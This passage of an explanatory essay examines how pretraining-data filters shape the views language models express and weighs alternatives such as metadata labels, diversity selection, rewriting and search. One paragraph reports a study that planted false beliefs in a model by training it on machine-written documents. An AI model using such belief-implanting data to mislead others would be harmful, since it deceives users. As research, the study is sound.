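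The critic argues that some of this lean reflects evidence. For example, economists have ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, so when the American right supports tariffs, an accurate answer about their effects may count as left-leaning. In the worked example, if the majority view is right 99% of the time, a model that states it with 94% confidence does better than one that states it with 80%. A model that states it with 50% confidence would do far worse, with a Brier score of 0.25. A test that rewards balance on every question would penalise the better-calibrated model.

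This defence covers only the factual part of an answer. Stanford researcher Andrew Hall told Schaul that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. Whether tariffs raise prices is a factual question, but whether protecting an industry is worth higher prices depends on what someone values, and no track record can show that one answer is right 99% of the time. OpenAI's model endorsed abolishing the electoral college and argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported. Evidence alone can't justify either position, so a one-sided answer on these questions is harder to defend.

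Neither test varied the training data, so the dispute is about finished assistants rather than filtering. Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers promote as alternatives to left-leaning chatbots, also gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have been trained on the same data as other chatbots, or on their answers. If so, the data may matter more than the developer's intentions, but the test can't separate the effect of the data from that of post-training.

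### Telling contested questions from settled ones

The same filter can help on settled questions and harm on contested ones, so a developer needs a way to tell them apart without first deciding who is right. The share of web pages on each side is a poor guide, since a refuted claim about vaccines can be very common online. The share after filtering is a worse guide, because a filter that turns an 80 to 20 split into 94 to 6 makes a contested question look settled. A model trained on the filtered pages may then be too confident to identify the question as contested.

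Expert assessments are better, especially if they consider evidence and agreement separately, as the IPCC does. Experts who agree despite thin evidence may simply share an assumption. An anonymous survey would help show whether informed people still disagree, including those who keep quiet in public, and repeating it would show whether opinions are still changing. These checks would also have to exclude disputes over values, where there may be no fact for evidence to settle.

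The developer could then estimate how often majorities are right by collecting past questions on which experts were divided in similar proportions and on similar evidence, and counting how often the majority view held up. This does not require a verdict on any current dispute. In the worked example, the developer only needs to know whether majorities are right more or less often than the break-even point of 87%. If they had been right in 160 of 200 past disputes, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points, which is just precise enough to place such questions below break-even. The main difficulty is that settled disputes may differ from open ones, because experts probably settle the easier ones first.

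## What can developers do instead of discarding documents?

A developer who can't reliably tell contested questions from settled ones could still discard fewer documents, or make up for what a filter removes. Researchers have judged most of these alternatives by test scores. Only the experiments on labelling and search measured anything close to a range of views, but even those didn't count the positions a model takes on contested questions.

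| Alternative | Main cost | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Filter less | Far more computing | Prediction error, test scores |
| Label documents by source or quality | Almost none | Test scores, toxicity, answers that differ by country |
| Select for variety | Some extra computing | Test scores, variety of subject and wording |
| Rewrite poor text | Running a model over the collection | Test scores, share of key points preserved |
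| Search when a user asks | Extra computing for each answer | Variety of claims |
| Publish what a filter removes | Labelling a sample of pages | Pass rates by author, dialect and subject |

### Filtering less

The main evidence for filtering less comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a 2026 study from Stanford. The researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

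| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repeated text | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules, which include the three above | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds DCLM's classifier and removes duplicates | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each filtered version and on the raw sample, often repeating the text many times. They then measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text, including FineWeb-Edu. At the smallest size, 15 million parameters, the model trained on the raw sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on most of the filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the raw sample eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models did so earlier in training.

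With larger samples, raw text needed more training to beat RefinedWeb's rules. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a sample of two billion tokens, and ten over a sample of ten billion. The researchers estimate that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat the rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, and they cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. Until training runs reach 10³⁰ operations, a developer who stops filtering will probably get lower test scores.

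The researchers also added two kinds of deliberately bad text to the raw sample, random strings of letters and web pages with their words shuffled. Both harmed small models, but they harmed larger models less. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them. The exception was the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which had not caught up when training ended. The shuffled pages may help because a page about France still has "France" near "Paris" after its words are shuffled.

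Random letters make no false claims, so this experiment does not show that models tolerate falsehoods. For those, the researchers derive a formula. Suppose a share p of the training documents relevant to a question give the right answer, and a filter has pass rates a_right for those documents and a_wrong for the rest. Filtering changes the logarithm of the right answer's probability by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × a_wrong / a_right)

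This is positive only if wrong documents pass less often than right ones. It restates the earlier pass-rate formula and shows that the benefit depends on p. If p is 92%, even a perfect filter adds only eight percentage points. If most documents repeat a misconception and p is 40%, a filter that passes wrong documents a quarter as often as right ones raises the right answer's share to 73%.

To see how common wrong pages are, the researchers searched the crawl for pages matching exam questions and had GPT-5 mini classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it, so p is about 92%. But few popular myths concern genetics exam questions, and p is probably much lower for questions about vaccines or diets. Filtering less would do the most harm on those topics, provided the stricter filter actually passes fewer false pages.

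On contested questions, an unfiltered crawl would keep view C in the earlier example at 5% of the pages instead of 1.4%, but it would also keep the web's own distortions, such as organised campaigns. The Stanford researchers did not test models' opinions.

### Repeating a small, strictly filtered set

Other researchers have found that strict filtering helps even when it leaves so little text that the model must train on it repeatedly. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with the RefinedWeb text its developers selected it from, which is ten times larger. For the same total amount of training, ten passes over the smaller set gave better test scores than one pass over the larger one.

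This result depended on increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorising. A model with 12.6 billion parameters trained for ten passes over the same text scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with double that. Repetition still did worse than a single pass over enough fresh text of the same quality, which scored 55.0.

*Repetition over Diversity* extends the result to German, which has much less text to choose from. The researchers scored 496 million web pages for coherence, information and educational value. About 5% passed all three filters, leaving 28 billion tokens. Models with 350 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens in total, which meant 3.6 passes over the strictest set.

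| Text | Share of pages that passed | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | no filter | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages | 61% | 36.5 |
| Pages that passed all three filters | 5% | 39.2 |

The strict set was still ahead after 7.2 passes. The benefit also remained when models were trained as assistants. After the same training on example answers, a one-billion-parameter model answered 24% of requests correctly if it had first trained on the strict set and 18% if it had first trained on random pages, as graded by three models.

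The coherence filter in the middle row could be a compromise. It removes garbled pages and fragments but keeps the rest, however informative they are. It produced more than two fifths of the gain while passing twelve times as many pages. It would probably remove fewer dissenting views than the strict filters, although it could still penalise informal writing. The researchers did not evaluate bias, and they warn that repetition might amplify any bias in the strict set.

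These results conflict less with the Stanford study than they seem to. Fang's team and the German team fixed the amount of training and made only one pass over the looser text. The Stanford team let models repeat the raw text too, and looked for the best result regardless of how much computing power it took. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than computing power, a few passes over the looser set would work better than many passes over the strict one.

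Repeating the filtered data does not restore a view that the filter has removed. If a filter keeps only three of the 100 pages that express a view, ten passes show the model the same three pages ten times each, rather than 100 different pages once. Repetition also leaves each view's share of the data as the filter left it.

### Labelling documents by source or quality

A developer can keep a doubtful document and add a label that gives the model a clue about what it is reading. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the labels out for the last tenth of training so the model could also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as a model trained without labels on 240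 billion. Converting the domain names into meaningless codes also worked, so the main benefit seems to come from showing the model which pages share a source.

One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The labelled model scored 38.5% and the standard one 35.2%. A model trained on the best 70% of the text, as selected by DCLM's classifier, scored 37.8%, as did one trained on 80 billion more tokens without labels or further selection. Some of these differences may be chance, since each model was trained only once and the full test has only 817 questions. The results give no sign that labelling reduces misconceptions less than further filtering does.

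Labels also give users some control. The labelled model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when each question followed the domain of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it followed the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. In principle, someone could ask about a disputed treatment under a medical journal's label and then under a patient forum's, and compare the answers. However, Gao and colleagues tested knowledge and toxicity, not opinions.

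Whether labels help depends on their type and precision. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that labelling documents with their web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then found in *Beyond URLs* that quality scores do help if they are precise enough. With labels giving FineWeb-Edu's score to a tenth of a point, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched a standard model trained on 100 billion. Scores rounded to whole points made no difference, so marking pages as good or bad would probably achieve little.

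Labels can also have drawbacks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study using artificial languages, found that labels improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. A model that has relied on labels becomes worse at working out from a few words what kind of text it is reading. At least one developer has adopted labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training documents were labelled by content type, language, domain and source.

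In *MAPLE*, the experiment closest to the question of views, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and changed the country named in the label. At three billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the model that saw labels only in the test. Training with labels also raised the score on GlobalOpinionQA, a test based on international opinion surveys, by 8.4 percentage points.

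This is some evidence that labels help a model keep different groups' answers apart instead of merging them into one default. But the evidence is about differences between countries, not disagreement within one. Labels also did not make up for missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training data, models were worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels.

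Labeling documents also doesn't necessarily stop a model from treating their false claims as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter assistant on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting a false claim (for example, that cakes bake at 450°F), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Every false document began with the same marker. The model still used the claim when answering ordinary requests, and for most claims, telling it that it had been trained on something false only slightly weakened the belief. The marker carried no information about reliability, but a source's name might. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports that models learned to follow the more reliable of two invented news sources.

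The labelling studies that used web crawls started with text that rules or classifiers had already filtered, so they show what labels add to filtering but not whether labels could replace it.

### Selecting for variety as well as quality

One simple way for developers to protect variety is to set a separate cut-off for each topic, region or type of page. For example, they could keep the top 10% of blogs and the top 10% of academic pages instead of the top 10% overall. In the earlier example of blogs and academic pages, this would leave dissent at 18% of the pages instead of cutting it to 13.5%. Separate cut-offs would not help if dissenting blogs scored lower than other blogs.

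Separate cut-offs might also lower test scores. Wettig and colleagues found that most of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier comes from changing the mix of topics and formats, so a developer who kept the original mix could lose most of that gain. The loss would probably be smaller with DCLM's classifier.

Newer methods measure variety document by document. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, converted each document into a list of numbers reflecting its content. They then repeatedly added the documents that differed most from those already chosen. The score of a candidate z is

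score(z) = zᵀ (XᵀX / n + λI)⁻¹ z

where X holds the lists for the n documents chosen so far and λI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high if z points in a direction that few of the chosen documents share. One-billion-parameter models trained on the 40% of web text chosen this way averaged 48.9% on seven tests, compared with 47.7% for random text. The team also found that DCLM's classifier had kept too little text related to programming, which made models worse at code. General language tests would not have revealed that gap, and they are equally unlikely to reveal missing opinions.

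Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, select for quality and variety together by maximising

α ln Q + (1 − α) ln V

where Q is the average FineWeb-Edu score of the chosen documents, V is their variety and α sets the balance. V uses the same formula as the effective number of views, but applies it to how similarly the documents would change a small model's parameters during training. Compared with random selection, choosing for variety alone raised average test scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and choosing for both raised them by about 1.5. The optimisation took about 8 hours of a graphics processor's time, compared with 576 for training each model.

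Neither measure of variety accounts for opinions. Two essays on rent control, one for and one against, share most of their vocabulary and would probably count as similar. If a collection had only essays in favour, adding a page about beekeeping might raise its variety score more than adding an essay against it. To protect views, a developer would have to label each document's stance and set a minimum for each position. The developer would also have to choose which positions to protect, because otherwise the minimums would protect false claims too.

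### Rewriting poor text

Since many pages fail quality filters because of bad writing or formatting, some researchers have a language model rewrite them. In one project, *Recycling the Web* (2025), 81.7% of the rewritten documents added to the training set came from pages that the filter would normally exclude. At every model size tested, models trained on the combined set did at least about as well as models trained on twice as much high-quality web text.

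Rewriting with a large model takes a lot of computing power and can lose information. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) instead trained small rewriting models, one with only a billion parameters. They rewarded these models for raising a page's quality rating while keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length. Adding the rewritten text improved average test scores by up to 14.5% for models with 400 million parameters, but by at most 4.7% for models with 2.8 billion. Their method was up to 87 times faster than the one in *Recycling the Web*.

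Rewriting documents could help minority views whose supporters write informally, because their pages would pass the quality filter at a rate closer to everyone else's. It would also help informally written falsehoods pass, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test of Wikipedia-style rewriting suggests.

Whether rewriting preserves a view depends on what the model changes. Yu and Xiong compared 30,000 documents before and after rewriting and found that their rewriter preserved 95% of the key points. It omitted up to 92% fewer points than earlier methods. These figures are encouraging, but the remaining 5% could include the qualifications that distinguish one position from another. If a patient writes that a drug "made me worse, whatever the trials found" and the rewriter produces "some patients report side effects", the new version keeps most of the facts but loses the objection to the trials.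 Simple prompting, without rewards for faithfulness to the original, tended to produce shorter text that read like a summary, which probably makes such losses more likely.

Using one rewriter for millions of pages would also make their wording more uniform, and the experiments with Chinese state media suggest that uniform phrasing has more influence on a model. Yu and Xiong acknowledge that rewritten text may carry the rewriting model's biases. They did not measure stance, but a researcher could label each document's stance before and after rewriting.

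### Adding views through search

Developers can give an assistant a search engine, so that it can find pages that a filter kept out of its training data. This is one of the few alternatives that researchers have tested on something like the range of views. In Wright and colleagues' study, search results raised the average effective number of claims in models' answers by about 70%, although more claims do not always mean more positions.

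Search can supply a missing view only if the assistant looks for it. A model that has never learned that a theory has critics may search for the theory and find mostly its supporters. A developer could reduce this problem by having the assistant routinely search for objections. Search engines also filter results by ranking them, and they may favour the same well-known sites as a quality classifier. Some of what the assistant finds will be false, so it still has to judge its sources, but it can name them so that the user can check them.

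### Publishing what a filter removes

Developers could also publish how many documents they had before and after each filter, broken down by topic, source and stance. Outsiders could then see which views a filter makes rarer and object before developers train the next model, though publishing the counts would not restore any text.

Measuring a filter's effect on stance is cheaper than labelling two whole collections. A developer can collect pages on a question from the unfiltered crawl, label their stances once, run the filter on them and count which ones pass. If n pages express a view and the filter's true pass rate for that view is a, the standard error of the measured rate is

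√(a(1 − a) / n)

With 500 pages and a pass rate of 10%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so Filter X's pass rates of 12% for view A and 3% for view C would be easy to tell apart. Finding 500 pages that express a rare view is hard, and a keyword search may miss pages by people who use unusual words.

Language models can do most of the labelling, but they may recognise one side's pages more often than the other's, as they did in Ceron and colleagues' test. Publishing the labelled sample along with the counts would let others check the labels. Developers who treat their filters as trade secrets could still release pass rates, which reveal much less than the filters themselves.

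Equal pass rates should not be the goal on every question. A filter should reject most pages claiming that vaccines cause autism, but if it rejected as many pages defending modified gravity, that would be a sign that it was filtering out one side of a contested question. Developers would therefore need to report pass rates separately for settled and contested questions, and explain how they classified each question.
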